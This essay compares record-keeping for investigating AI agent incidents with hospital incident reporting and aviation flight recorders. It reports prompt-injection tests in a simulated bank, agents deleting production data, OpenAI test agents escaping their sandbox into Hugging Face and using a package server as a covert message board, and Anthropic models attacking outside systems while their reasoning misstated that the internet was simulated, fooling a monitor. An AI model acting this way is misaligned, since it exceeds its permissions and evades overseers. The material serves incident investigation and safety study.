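Developers can have an agent log a short explanation before each action. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps. Agents in a simulated bank carried out 694 tasks, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. A language model read the tool calls and results of each run and was asked to name a source for what had happened. It then did the same with the agent's explanatory paragraph added. Adding the paragraph made the text 13.9% longer and left the answer unchanged in 642 of the 694 runs.

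This result is weak evidence that explanations are a waste of space, because both answers were "none" in 607 of the 642 unchanged pairs. The runs contained little for a reader to find, since most attacks either never reached the agent or did not work. Under the study's fixed rules, only 23 runs contained an incident, 394 did not and 277 remained unresolved. Only three had a record that linked the harmful action to an earlier input that could count as its source.

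Without these pairs, 87 remain in which the model named a source at least once, and the paragraph changed the answer in 52 of them. Yun and colleagues don't report whether the changes were improvements, and they treat the figure only as a measure of how stable the answers were. It doesn't show that explanations are useless in an investigation of real harm, where there is a source to find. The agents also had to write the paragraph in every run, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have behaved without that requirement.

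Yun and colleagues then chose 64 runs in which an agent had used a specific value, such as an account number, and asked two models which earlier records contained that value. Including the agent's explanation didn't help here either. GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 60 cases without the explanation and 55 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64 without it and 63 with it. These differences are too small to show that the explanation made the models less accurate.

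A harder question was which record the agent had cited. In one case, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. In its explanation, it cited an input called "in-3". Nothing in the log shows that "in-3" is the bill, though the bill is the obvious candidate. Confirming it requires a table that links each label to a record, which the researchers provided in one version and withheld in the other. Sonnet correctly named the bill both times, but it had evidence for its answer only when it had the table.

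In 28 of the 64 cases, the table was needed to settle the question. Without it, Sonnet still named a source in 26 of the 28, and 22 of its answers matched the full record. With the table, 24 of its answers were correct and supported by the evidence. Across all 64 cases, its agreement with the full record rose only from 46 to 49. Counting only right answers would therefore make the table seem hardly worth keeping.

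An investigator cannot tell lucky guesses like these from wrong ones. A second opinion is not enough to separate them, since Luna and Sonnet made the same correct but unsupported guess in 11 cases. Even with the table, both models gave 15 unjustified answers out of 64. A simple program that matched the text and looked up the labels made no mistakes, and it declined to answer whenever the table was needed and missing. For a question this narrow, a small linking field and a mechanical check worked better than an explanation and a capable reader.

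### Missing authorisation in three public cases

Real incidents don't come with an answer key, so researchers can only ask how much of each event the evidence covers. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, did this for three cases in which a coding agent issued a destructive command:

- In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database.
- In August 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor reported on a forum that its agent had issued a command to delete the user's home directory.
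- In February 2026, a session of Anthropic's Claude Code wiped the course platform of DataTalks.Club, including two and a half years of student submissions. The operator restored it from backups.

Solozobov scores a decision on seven properties, giving one point for each that the evidence covers fully, half a point for partial coverage and nothing for a gap. All three cases got the same marks. Public accounts identified the agent and its action, and partly covered the information the agent had and the state of the system afterwards. They omitted the applicable policy and the agent's permissions. The seventh property, the model's reasoning, counted as a full point although it was hidden. Each case scored four points out of seven, or 57.1%, against an average of 71.1% for comparable synthetic cases.

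Neither percentage means much. The model gives full credit for hidden reasoning on the assumption that a description of what the agent was allowed to do can replace it, but these cases lacked that description too. If reasoning scored nothing, the result would be 43%. The synthetic cases always include the agent's permissions because Solozobov built them that way. Including them adds 14.3 points, about as much as the whole difference of 14.0. Solozobov calls the exercise a feasibility test, not a validation, and notes that nobody independent checked the scores.

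The pattern of the gaps is more informative, because in each case an outsider can learn what the agent did but not whether anyone had authorised it. This fits Shi and DiFranzo's finding that public documents describe agents' tools more clearly than their authority. The gap is in the public accounts, and the companies may hold better records. Replit afterwards announced measures such as narrower permissions and longer periods for undoing changes. Solozobov also takes these as a sign that Replit's evidence had been inadequate, but they mainly prevent or reverse damage. Narrower permissions do not improve the record of who approved an action unless somebody also logs the approval.

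### What OpenAI and Anthropic could establish

Two AI companies have investigated serious incidents with full access to their own logs. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report lists the steps of the break-in with dates and attributes many of them to one of two models.

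According to Chaos Labs' *From "Sandboxed" Evals to Production Exploits*, a company blog post, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events when it disclosed the break-in but did not know which AI models were behind them. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating an alert about their own systems found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies could match their records because the same few identifiers appeared in both.

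OpenAI had earlier evidence that something was wrong. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the internal network. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using a server for software packages as an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance. Adding fields to the records would not have fixed that lack of awareness.

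Many test runs used the same credential for the package server, so an entry with that credential could not by itself show which agent had made a request. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new runs.

On some points OpenAI can report only an absence of evidence. It confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted software image on the package server with their own version, but found no evidence that any other run had used the altered image. It also has no evidence that its agents' activity on Hugging Face in May was connected with the July break-in. The strength of such statements depends on how completely the logs cover the events, which outsiders can't check. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

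Anthropic's investigation started from complete transcripts of its models' attacks on outside systems. In all four incidents, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic could establish these facts and the sequence of the model's actions from its records. The transcripts were less useful for explaining why the models carried on, because Anthropic had already found that it could not take the models' stated beliefs at face value.

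Anthropic's researchers tested possible causes by re-running the models from chosen points in the transcripts with small changes. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, so the missing information about scope was probably an important cause. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. A reminder of the limits of its task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the transcript, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighed the instruction. A clearer statement of scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack but done much less to prevent the one by Mythos 5.

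Re-runs can also show that a reassuring transcript isn't typical. In one transcript, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most of the re-runs. The trace of a single run can't show how likely its outcome was.

The reasoning text was misleading as well as incomplete. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1%. Anthropic also tested an automatic monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour in reasoning text. It would have missed this incident because it concluded from the text that the environment was simulated. The tool results in the same trace were better evidence than the model's account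 of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that its edited transcripts don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions and that language models did much of the grading. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it, but few outsiders have the access they would need to repeat the re-runs.

Finding the incidents was a separate problem, and a field for the intended network settings would not have helped, because it would have recorded that the tests had no internet access. For its widest search, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of actual connections, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

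### Model readers and human investigators

None of these benchmarks measured how well people find a cause when fields are missing, and Yun and colleagues state that they tested no investigators. Some of the results still apply to people, because even an expert could not tell apart the paired runs that looked identical after Zhu and Pu hid the decisions. Most of the other scores depend on the reader. Given the same full traces, one model scored 34% and two others scored 97%.

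Newer scores on Who&When support the same conclusion. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues published a method that maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forward to the failure. With the model GLM-5.2, the method identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%. When the same model read each log in one pass, it scored 62.5% and 17.9%. The logs were the same, so much of the early failure on this benchmark came from how models read them rather than from the missing inputs.

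On a successor, Who&When Pro, the method found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, and the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 that came from multi-agent systems. Those runs are easier, because researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and simply reading the log gave the right step in 69.7% of cases. Deng and colleagues compared methods and did not remove fields from the logs, so their results do not show whether a better reader would narrow the gap that Chen and colleagues found between full and partial traces, or widen it by making better use of the extra fields.

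Human experts also disagree with each other. The three who labelled TraceElephant had the full traces, and before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of a model's "errors" may be steps on which experts would disagree.

Human investigators can also take steps that most of these tests rule out, such as interviewing the employee who typed the request, asking for another team's log or phoning another company, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. A field missing from one record matters less if they can find the same information elsewhere, so the benchmarks may overstate the harm done by any single missing field.

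These tests may understate how much harder long records are to investigate. The Who&When logs used in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) have a median length of 2,400 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, so a person could read a typical log in a few minutes. Raj and colleagues also collected 50 failures with complete records, including settings, test results and files, and the median length of those was 286,000 tokens. They report that investigators in the Hugging Face case had to work through more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and that each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

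A model is likely to do much of the first reading of records that size, so its weaknesses become weaknesses of the investigation. On the 50 long records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking it three more times to reconsider its answer raised the score to 0.479, while telling it to look for evidence it had not yet read raised it to 0.608. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction. On another benchmark, where the median record had 100,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 gave its first answer after reading about 20,000 and had read only about 24,000 after the extra rounds. On short logs, which it had largely read the first time, further rounds often turned right answers into wrong ones.

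## What clinicians record under time pressure

In all of these tests and investigations, the record already existed, and software had usually written it. People who have to write a record during other work may write it badly or not at all. Hospitals are a good place to study this problem because researchers have measured how long hospital records take to write and how many are missing.

Hospital staff write a clinical note for every patient. Colleagues rely on it to continue the treatment, so they soon notice if it is missing. Staff write an incident report only when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Nobody needs that report to treat the patient, nobody can easily see that it is missing, and the person writing it may have caused the event. Logging every routine use of an AI system is more like writing clinical notes, and reporting that an agent emailed a stranger is more like filing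 an incident report.

### Clinical notes and AI note-taking

Clinical notes take up a large part of the working day. In simulated primary care consultations, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026) found that clinicians who wrote their own notes spent 36.3% of the encounter on them. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) reports an average of 254 seconds of writing per patient during the shift, across 10,336 real encounters. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients in eight hours would spend about 85 minutes writing.

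Many hospitals have tried to reduce this time by changing who writes the note, without changing what it has to contain. An AI scribe drafts the note from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician corrects it. *Beyond human ears* cites one health system in which more than 7,000 physicians used AI scribes in over 2.5 million encounters within 14 months.

In the emergency department study, physicians spent an average of 173 seconds writing when they used a scribe. After adjustment for differences between patients and encounters, the saving was 73 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes a shift if a physician used the scribe every time. The study used existing records, so it can't rule out that physicians used the scribe mainly for encounters that were easier to write up. In the simulation, the share of time spent on notes fell to 11.2%, but whole encounters were not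 significantly shorter.

The time that a digital scribe appears to save can shrink considerably when its users are compared with clinicians who don't use one. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes 12 dermatologists whose daily writing time fell from 90 to 70 minutes. It also describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which writing time per encounter fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. The users saved about 30 seconds per encounter, but the non-users saved about 18, so the scribe may account for only 12 seconds of the reduction.

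A review from October 2026, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, cites a multi-site study in which scribes saved 13.4 minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or less than 3%. It also cites a randomised trial in which two AI scribes improved clinicians' well-being and one of them reduced their perceived workload. Clinicians may therefore feel more relief than we would expect from the time saved alone.

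The same review warns that AI notes can leave things out and contain invented content. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) summarises a comparison by Morey and colleagues of AI and human scribes in 710 encounters. The AI notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children, and physicians typed more and spent longer in the notes with the AI. It also covers a study by Preiksaitis and colleagues, which found that notes were shorter with AI. This could mean less padding or lost detail. As with any blank, if a note doesn't mention chest pain, a reader can't tell whether the patient never mentioned any or the software dropped it.

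None of these studies removed fields from the note, so they can't show whether clinicians write better records when a hospital asks for less. They show that software can take over much of the writing and leave the clinician to check it. Scribes also do little for incident reporting, because somebody first has to decide that an incident has happened.

### How many harmful events hospitals miss

To measure under-reporting, a hospital needs a second source that shows what its own incident reports leave out. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified cases of harm in a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded those cases.

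HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that these systems captured 14% of patient harm. According to a 2012 summary of the report on AHRQ PSNet, from a US health research agency, staff had not reported any of the "never events" in the sample, which are errors so serious that they should never happen. A likely reason, according to the summary, is that staff were confused about which errors to report.

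The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 770 patients discharged in October 2018 had 299 harm events, and that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The hospitals had not captured 49% of the 266, and the answer was unclear for another 16%, which leaves about 35% definitely captured. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 14% because it includes other surveillance systems as well as incident reports.

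The reasons hospitals gave have little to do with the length of a form. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* breaks down the missed events:

- Staff did not regard 46% as harm, and explained them as known complications or side effects.
- Staff found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease.
- For 16%, reporting was not standard practice because the event did not meet the hospital's criteria. Several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death.
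- Staff conceded that they should have captured 8%.

A shorter form could most directly have helped with that last 8%. For most of the others, the process stopped before anyone would have opened a form. These explanations may be incomplete, because hospitals gave them in 2023 for events from 2018, and "known complication" is an easier answer than "we were too busy". A burdensome form could also reduce reporting indirectly if it encourages a hospital to set a high threshold for what it reports. Even so, the figures suggest that hospitals lose more reports through narrow definitions of harm than through unfinished paperwork.

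Organisations that use AI could easily miss out on reports in the same way. An employee who sees an agent invent a reference or contact the wrong person may not report it because they regard it as a known limitation of the technology, much as a surgeon may regard an infection as a known complication.

Making a report compulsory does not guarantee that anyone will send it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked at the 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and hospitals reported 5. The sample is small, but hospitals had already recorded these events in their own systems.

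### What staff give as their reasons

In surveys, however, staff often put lack of time at or near the top of their reasons for not reporting incidents. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) is the largest collection of this evidence. It covers 110 studies published up to May 2014 and counts 748 mentions of barriers to reporting.

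Fear of the consequences, including lawsuits, blame and the judgement of colleagues, was the most common type of barrier to reporting in the review, with 161 mentions. The reporting process came second with 110. Within that group, the time needed to complete a report was mentioned most often (29 times), followed by the complexity of the process (28) and a lack of anonymity or confidentiality (22). Time makes up only 4% of all the barriers mentioned, and time and complexity together make up less than 8%.

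These counts are a poor measure of how strongly each barrier affects behaviour. A mention counts once whether it comes from eight people or two thousand, and an article can contribute several mentions of the same barrier. Archer and colleagues also have a separate category for the work environment, which covers staffing and activity levels, so some of the pressure on staff time is probably counted there. Most of the studies used questionnaires, and the review excluded studies that tested ways to increase reporting.

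For *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (2022), Kurihara, Watari and colleagues asked 5,810 doctors in their first two years of training what barriers there were to reporting incidents. The residents could choose more than one of eight options.

| Barrier | All residents | Had not reported in the past year | Had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
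| Reporting takes time | 45.1% | 39.1% | 51.9% |
| Doesn't know the criteria | 32.5% | 39.3% | 24.8% |
| Doesn't know the procedure | 18.0% | 28.9% | 5.6% |
| Mental burden | 13.4% | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| No feedback | 9.8% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Senior doctors tend not to report | 8.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| No improvement would follow | 6.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Expects punishment | 6.3% | 6.9% | 5.5% |

Residents who had filed a report were more likely to complain about the time reporting takes than those who had not. They knew from experience how long a report takes, and although that had not stopped them from filing at least one, it may have stopped them from filing others. Among those who had not filed any, unclear criteria were as common a complaint as time, and nearly three in ten did not know the procedure. A shorter form would not help a doctor who doesn't know which events to report or how to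 report them.

The non-reporters' answers also need some caution, because about 40% of them had not encountered an incident during the year and were describing only what might deter them from reporting. But 1,842 residents, or 41% of those who had encountered an incident, reported none.

Fear ranks first in the international review and last in the Japanese survey. This is partly because Archer and colleagues grouped many kinds of fear together, while the Japanese questionnaire listed punishment and mental burden separately. Doctors may also find lack of time an easier reason to give, because it doesn't require them to admit fear or criticise a colleague. Fear probably also matters more in some workplaces than others, which is one reason aviation authorities protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

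Evidence from the English National Health Service (NHS) suggests that the complaint about time is partly about wasted effort. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies from before a recent reform. In one, mental health staff called time the biggest barrier and were frustrated at having to type in information that other hospital systems already held. Software that fills in this information can make a form quicker to complete without removing any fields.

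Many of these staff also had little reason to think a report would be worth the effort. In a survey of 267 staff by Bovis and colleagues, which Louch and colleagues include, a third had never reported an incident. Of those who had, only 28% had received feedback, and 60% had noticed similar incidents happening again. HHS OIG's 2025 report somewhat supports this scepticism, as it found that US hospitals investigated few of the harm events they captured and made improvements after even fewer.

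In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues (2026) heard similar complaints in focus groups with 123 staff at three South African hospitals. Participants found the reporting procedures clear but lengthy, feared the consequences of reporting, and often did not learn what happened to their reports. The reporting form also did not match the written procedure, a mismatch that adds work but no information. The focus groups can't show how many reports each problem prevented.

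### What happened when hospitals changed the form

Staff complaints about incident reporting can differ widely from staff behaviour, as they did at a radiotherapy service in Sydney. In the baseline survey for *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments*, Adamson, Beldham-Collins and colleagues (2021) asked 94 staff about the obstacles to reporting. The most common was time (31%), followed by not understanding the system (22%), difficulty getting into it (20%) and fear of negative action (18%). Of the 46 people who had not reported anything in six months, 34 had seen nothing to report, and only one had chosen not to.

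One of the two health districts then replaced its paper forms with an electronic system inside the software staff already used for treatment. Crouch, Adamson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in radiation oncology*, repeated the survey there after a year. The share of staff who said reporting takes too long had risen from 31% to 35%. But the share who saw no barriers had also risen, from 34% to 43%, and reports had increased from 134 to 164 per 1,000 courses of treatment.

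The rise in complaints about time amounts to about one extra person between surveys of 70 and 65 people, which is too small to mean much. Crouch and colleagues suggest that time may have become more noticeable as other barriers fell. Reporting increased by 22% even though complaints about the time it takes did not fall.

The cause of the increase is less clear, because the district also trained staff, set up a team to review each report within 24 hours, and sent out newsletters about what it had learned. The share of staff who thought the department could learn from incidents rose from 24% to 46%. The new system also encouraged staff to report minor breaches of procedure, so part of the increase in reports may come from a wider definition of what to report.

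*Speak Up For Safety* (Kanaley, Sosa and Brown, 2022) tested a shorter form more directly. A children's hospital in New York State let staff choose between the original form, which had 16 required fields, and a new one with 7. Over 24 months, reports on the short form rose nearly eightfold, from 0.96 to 7.38 per 1,000 patient-days. The median monthly number of reports of all kinds rose only 17%, from 188 to 220.

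The second figure is the better measure of adherence. The first would rise even if staff only switched from the long form to the short one, or as the hospital introduced the short form on more wards. The 17% increase can't be attributed entirely to the form being shorter. The hospital also announced the form, trained staff on individual units and later added it to a course on preventing errors, and Kanaley and colleagues saw the most notable increase after that last step. There was no comparison hospital, so it is also unclear how much reporting would have grown anyway.

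Kanaley and colleagues also do not report whether the short forms were good enough to find causes. Suppose investigators could identify the cause from half of the long reports but only a third of the short ones. If every report had been long before the change and short afterwards, investigators would have identified 94 causes a month from 188 reports before it, and about 73 from 220 reports after it. These proportions are invented, but they show why a count of reports is not enough to judge a shorter form.

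*Improving error reporting at the ICU* describes how an intensive care unit in Amsterdam made reports easier to start by adding an "incident button" to the electronic patient record. In the first 12 weeks, staff reported as many adverse events as in the previous 12 months. The article says the button helped most among several changes, and that reports made inside the patient's file contained more complete and accessible information. If so, both adherence and completeness improved. But reporting had already been growing since 2009, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether staff kept using the button once it was no longer new.

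A more structured form can also collect more information. *A scoping review of patient safety research*, which covers work in Ireland, includes a comparison between a set form for complications within 30 days and the traditional method of reporting them for review meetings. The form recorded 547 complications, 73% more than the 316 recorded by the traditional method. A specific question can remind staff of an event they would not have thought to mention, so removing it to save time could reduce what they report.

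None of these projects changed only the length of a form. They provide better evidence for making reports easy to find and start, and for telling staff what to report, than for cutting fields. Many staff describe fear and a lack of feedback as barriers to reporting, but these projects either did not address those barriers or changed them along with everything else, so the separate effect of each barrier remains unknown.

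### England's longer questionnaire

The largest test of what happens when a form gets longer comes from England, where the National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003. *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care* describes each report as containing categories, such as the patient's age and the date, place and severity of the incident, and three open questions: what happened, why the reporter thought it had happened, and what might have prevented it.

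The replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events, has more questions. CHFT, an NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services), told staff in *A change to logging incidents in Datix* to expect extra mandatory questions, such as which things were involved in the incident. Mersey Care (2023), another trust, also announced additional questions. NHS England, which runs the national system, conceded that some reports might take longer. In a statement reproduced in the staff handbook *LFPSE* (Happy Healthy Lives, 2023), it argued that shorter forms are "not fit for purpose" if they don't collect information that can improve safety.

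Patient Safety Learning's *LFPSE service correspondence with NHS England* records that in 2022 the charity raised some staff's concerns about the change. NHS England then let trusts switch off two of the new event types while it explored their use, and trusts received an optional six-month extension.

The monthly counts in NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* and the later total in its *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* show no fall in the number of reports as trusts moved to the new system. A fall would be expected if longer forms greatly reduced reporting. The averages below combine both systems.

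| Period | System in use | Average incidents recorded per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Almost entirely old | 195,000 |
| 2022 | Mostly old | 214,000 |
| January to September 2023 | Mostly old | 231,000 |
| July to December 2024 | New | 250,000 |
| January to March 2026 | New | 268,000 |

Reporting was already growing before the change, so the higher numbers do not show that the new questions encouraged more reporting. Growth may have slowed, from about 10% between 2021 and 2022 to about 7% a year between 2022 and late 2024. The figure for 2023 is less reliable because many organisations kept using the old system after joining the new one, and NHS England doesn't know how many incidents they reported twice.

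The new system also changed how reports reach the national database. Trusts had to extract and upload their reports to the old system by hand, while the new one receives them automatically as staff submit them. The typical delay between an incident and its arrival in the database fell from about 20 days to less than one. A longer questionnaire may have discouraged some reports while easier transmission made up for the loss, and national totals can't separate the two effects.

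Outside hospitals, reporting rose in family doctors' practices but fell in pharmacies after England introduced a new national reporting system. NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service* promised simple online forms that would make reporting easier in places such as family doctors' practices. Those practices sent 1,029 reports to the old system over three and a half years, and 1,554 to the new one in the first three months of 2026. Pharmacy reports fell from about 2,200 a month to about 1,300. Most pharmacies had used their own reporting software and switched late. In early 2026, every NHS trust submitted reports, but only 12% of pharmacies and 9% of family doctors' practices did.

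The quality of some basic fields got worse. According to the transition report, only 114 of about 7.6 million records in the old system lacked an incident date. In early 2026, 39,054 of 804,069 records lacked one, or nearly 5%. The monthly number of incidents that staff graded as fatal rose by 128% after the change. NHS England doubts that this reflects a real increase in harm, and suggests that staff may be coding incidents less accurately in an unfamiliar system. The old system's manual upload delayed records, but NHS England notes that it also gave trusts a chance to check the grading first.

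A field can be filled in on almost every record and still explain very little. In early 2026, all but three of the 804,069 incident records had an answer to the question about what was involved, with options such as medication, devices and software. Most of the answers were "none of the above". NHS England expects this, because the question is mainly meant to identify records that matter to the bodies it shares data with, such as regulators, and also to direct reporters to further questions about particular subjects.

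### The WHO's minimal model

The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to define the minimum information an incident report needs for people to learn from the incident and prevent similar ones. WHO's *Minimal Information Model User Guide* gives two reasons. Many countries have no national collection of incident reports and need a simple way to start. Countries that do collect them often struggle to extract anything useful from the volume of data.

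The second reason concerns the people who read reports. When a hospital cannot investigate the reports it already has, additional fields take up staff time without helping anyone find a cause. Carl Macrae, who co-wrote the 2025 review by Louch and colleagues, had earlier criticised health services because they "collect too much and do too little". A smaller set of fields also makes it easier to compare hospitals or countries, provided they all define the fields the same way.

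The design of a form's fields matters as well as their number. England's old system brought in around 200,000 reports a month, but its fixed lists of answers made them hard to learn from. NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* (2024) criticises the old lists for mixing up incidents, their outcomes and the factors that contributed to them. Analysts could count the entries but could not easily tell how care had gone wrong, which the new questions are meant to capture.

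NHS England, however, requires only a core set of data before the national system will accept a report. A trust can add fields for its own use, which stay in its local software. Staff can also correct or complete a report after submitting it, and the national record updates each time.

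## Flight recorders and aviation safety reports

Aviation relies on written reports, as hospitals do, but airliners also carry a flight data recorder, which records measurements such as altitude and airspeed on every flight and is built to survive a crash. It takes none of the crew's time and records whether or not anyone notices a problem. A pilot, mechanic or other worker writes a safety report afterwards, often about an accident that nearly happened.

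In the United States, two agencies have disagreed for decades about how much a flight recorder should measure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has repeatedly asked for more measurements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and must weigh each measurement against its cost.

### From four measurements to 88

The first recorders that US airlines had to carry, from July 1958, scratched a line for each measurement onto metal foil. The foil moved about six inches an hour, so a whole accident might cover only a tenth of an inch (Grossi, 2006, *Aviation Recorder Overview*). Investigators read the scratches through a microscope. Later recorders stored the measurements as numbers, and the FAA expanded the list of required measurements in stages.

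| Year of rule | Aircraft covered | Measurements required |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Large airliners flying above 25,000 feet | 4, plus the time |
| 1987 | Designs approved before October 1969 | 11 |
| 1987 | New aircraft built to those older designs | 17 |
| 1997 | Built by October 1991 | 18 to 22 |
| 1997 | Built between October 1991 and August 2000 | 34 |
| 1997 | Built after August 2000 | 57 |
| 1997 | Built after August 2002 | 88 |

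A 1972 rule had already required recorders to capture more measurements, including sideways acceleration and the position of the flight controls, but only on aircraft designs approved after September 1969. The Boeing 737 was an older design, so an airline could buy a new one in the 1980s and record little more than the 1957 rule had required.

According to Grossi, the FAA repeatedly gave cost as its main reason for rejecting the NTSB's requests. In *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987), the FAA agreed that more data is always preferable, but it turned down a list of 32 measurements for new aircraft in favour of 17. It believed that its shorter lists were enough to identify the probable cause of an accident.

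The same document reports that 37 foil recorders (48%) in accident and incident files from January 1983 to February 1986 had at least one measurement that was not working properly. Even though no person had to enter the data, a required field was often missing when investigators needed it.

### The two Boeing 737 crashes

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 rolled to the right and dived as it approached Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427 rolled to the left and dived near Pittsburgh, killing all 132. Both aircraft were 737s, and investigators suspected the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. A large rudder movement also makes the aircraft roll.

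Pilots move the rudder with pedals, but an automatic system called the yaw damper also makes small corrections. The NTSB explains in its accident report that these corrections do not move the pedals. An investigator who knows only which way the nose swung therefore can't tell how the pilots used the pedals.

The recorder on flight 585 stored altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the times when the crew used the radio. The one on flight 427 stored six more measurements, because USAir had already upgraded it to record the 11 that the FAA required from 1995. Those 11 were still not enough. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-95-29* (1995) lists what was missing: the positions of the pilots' controls and of the surfaces they move, sideways acceleration, and whether the autopilot was on.

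Suppose the rudder swung left. If the pilot had pressed the left pedal, the likely cause would be human error. If the pilot had pressed the right pedal, the mechanism must have reversed the command. If nobody had pressed either pedal, an automatic system might be at fault. The aircraft's heading could look much the same in all three cases. Recording both the rudder and the pedals would help investigators distinguish them, although the NTSB warned that investigators sometimes need further information to tell whether the controls moved the control surface or the surface moved the controls.

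The wreckage could not supply the missing information. The NTSB eventually found that a valve in the rudder's hydraulic system could jam without leaving obvious physical evidence, and that the rudder could then move opposite to the pilot's command. It reached that conclusion in March 1999, four and a half years after flight 427 crashed, having held two public hearings and run what an NTSB press release called "an extremely long series of tests". The NTSB gave the same explanation for flight 585, which had crashed eight years before this finding and for which its first investigation had found no cause.

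Both conclusions included the words "most likely". AVweb's *USAir 427*, which compares the views of the parties to the investigation, quotes the airline as saying that everyone seemed to agree the rudder had moved fully to the left. The parties disagreed about why it had moved. In its submission, Boeing described the recorder's information as inadequate to prove definitive events.

No one can say how much sooner a fuller record would have led the NTSB to the fault. Flight 427 had broken into very small pieces, and the failure was unusual. The NTSB claimed that extra measurements would have let it quickly identify any abnormal rudder movement, but it was arguing for better recorders at the time. Its case is stronger because witnesses from the FAA, manufacturers and airlines agreed at a hearing that more measurements would have helped.

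### What fuller recorders made possible

Two accidents from 1994 show how much faster an investigation can go when the flight recorder captures more measurements. On 31 October, an ATR-72 whose recorder captured 98 measurements crashed at Roselawn, Indiana. Within hours of receiving the recorder, the NTSB knew the main events that had led to the loss of control. As the angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached five degrees, the autopilot switched off, and within a quarter of a second the ailerons, the panels on the wings that roll an aircraft, swung almost to their limit. The NTSB issued urgent safety recommendations within days. When it wrote its letter four months later, it knew it had to explain the aileron movement but had not yet established the probable cause.

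In February, both engines of a Saab 340B had failed during a descent into Baton Rouge. Its recorder stored 128 measurements, including the positions of the levers that control engine power. The lever positions showed that the crew had moved the levers into a range that the flight manual prohibits in the air, just as the propellers began to spin too fast. The NTSB could therefore rule out a propeller fault like one that had affected another type of aircraft. The lever positions were useful because they would have been different if the propeller had been at fault.

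These were different accidents in different aircraft, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the recorder. But the NTSB also investigated 12 less serious 737 incidents after the two crashes, all involving odd rudder movements or unexplained rolling. None of the recorders stored the positions of the controls or the rudder, so investigators had to rely mostly on what the crews remembered.

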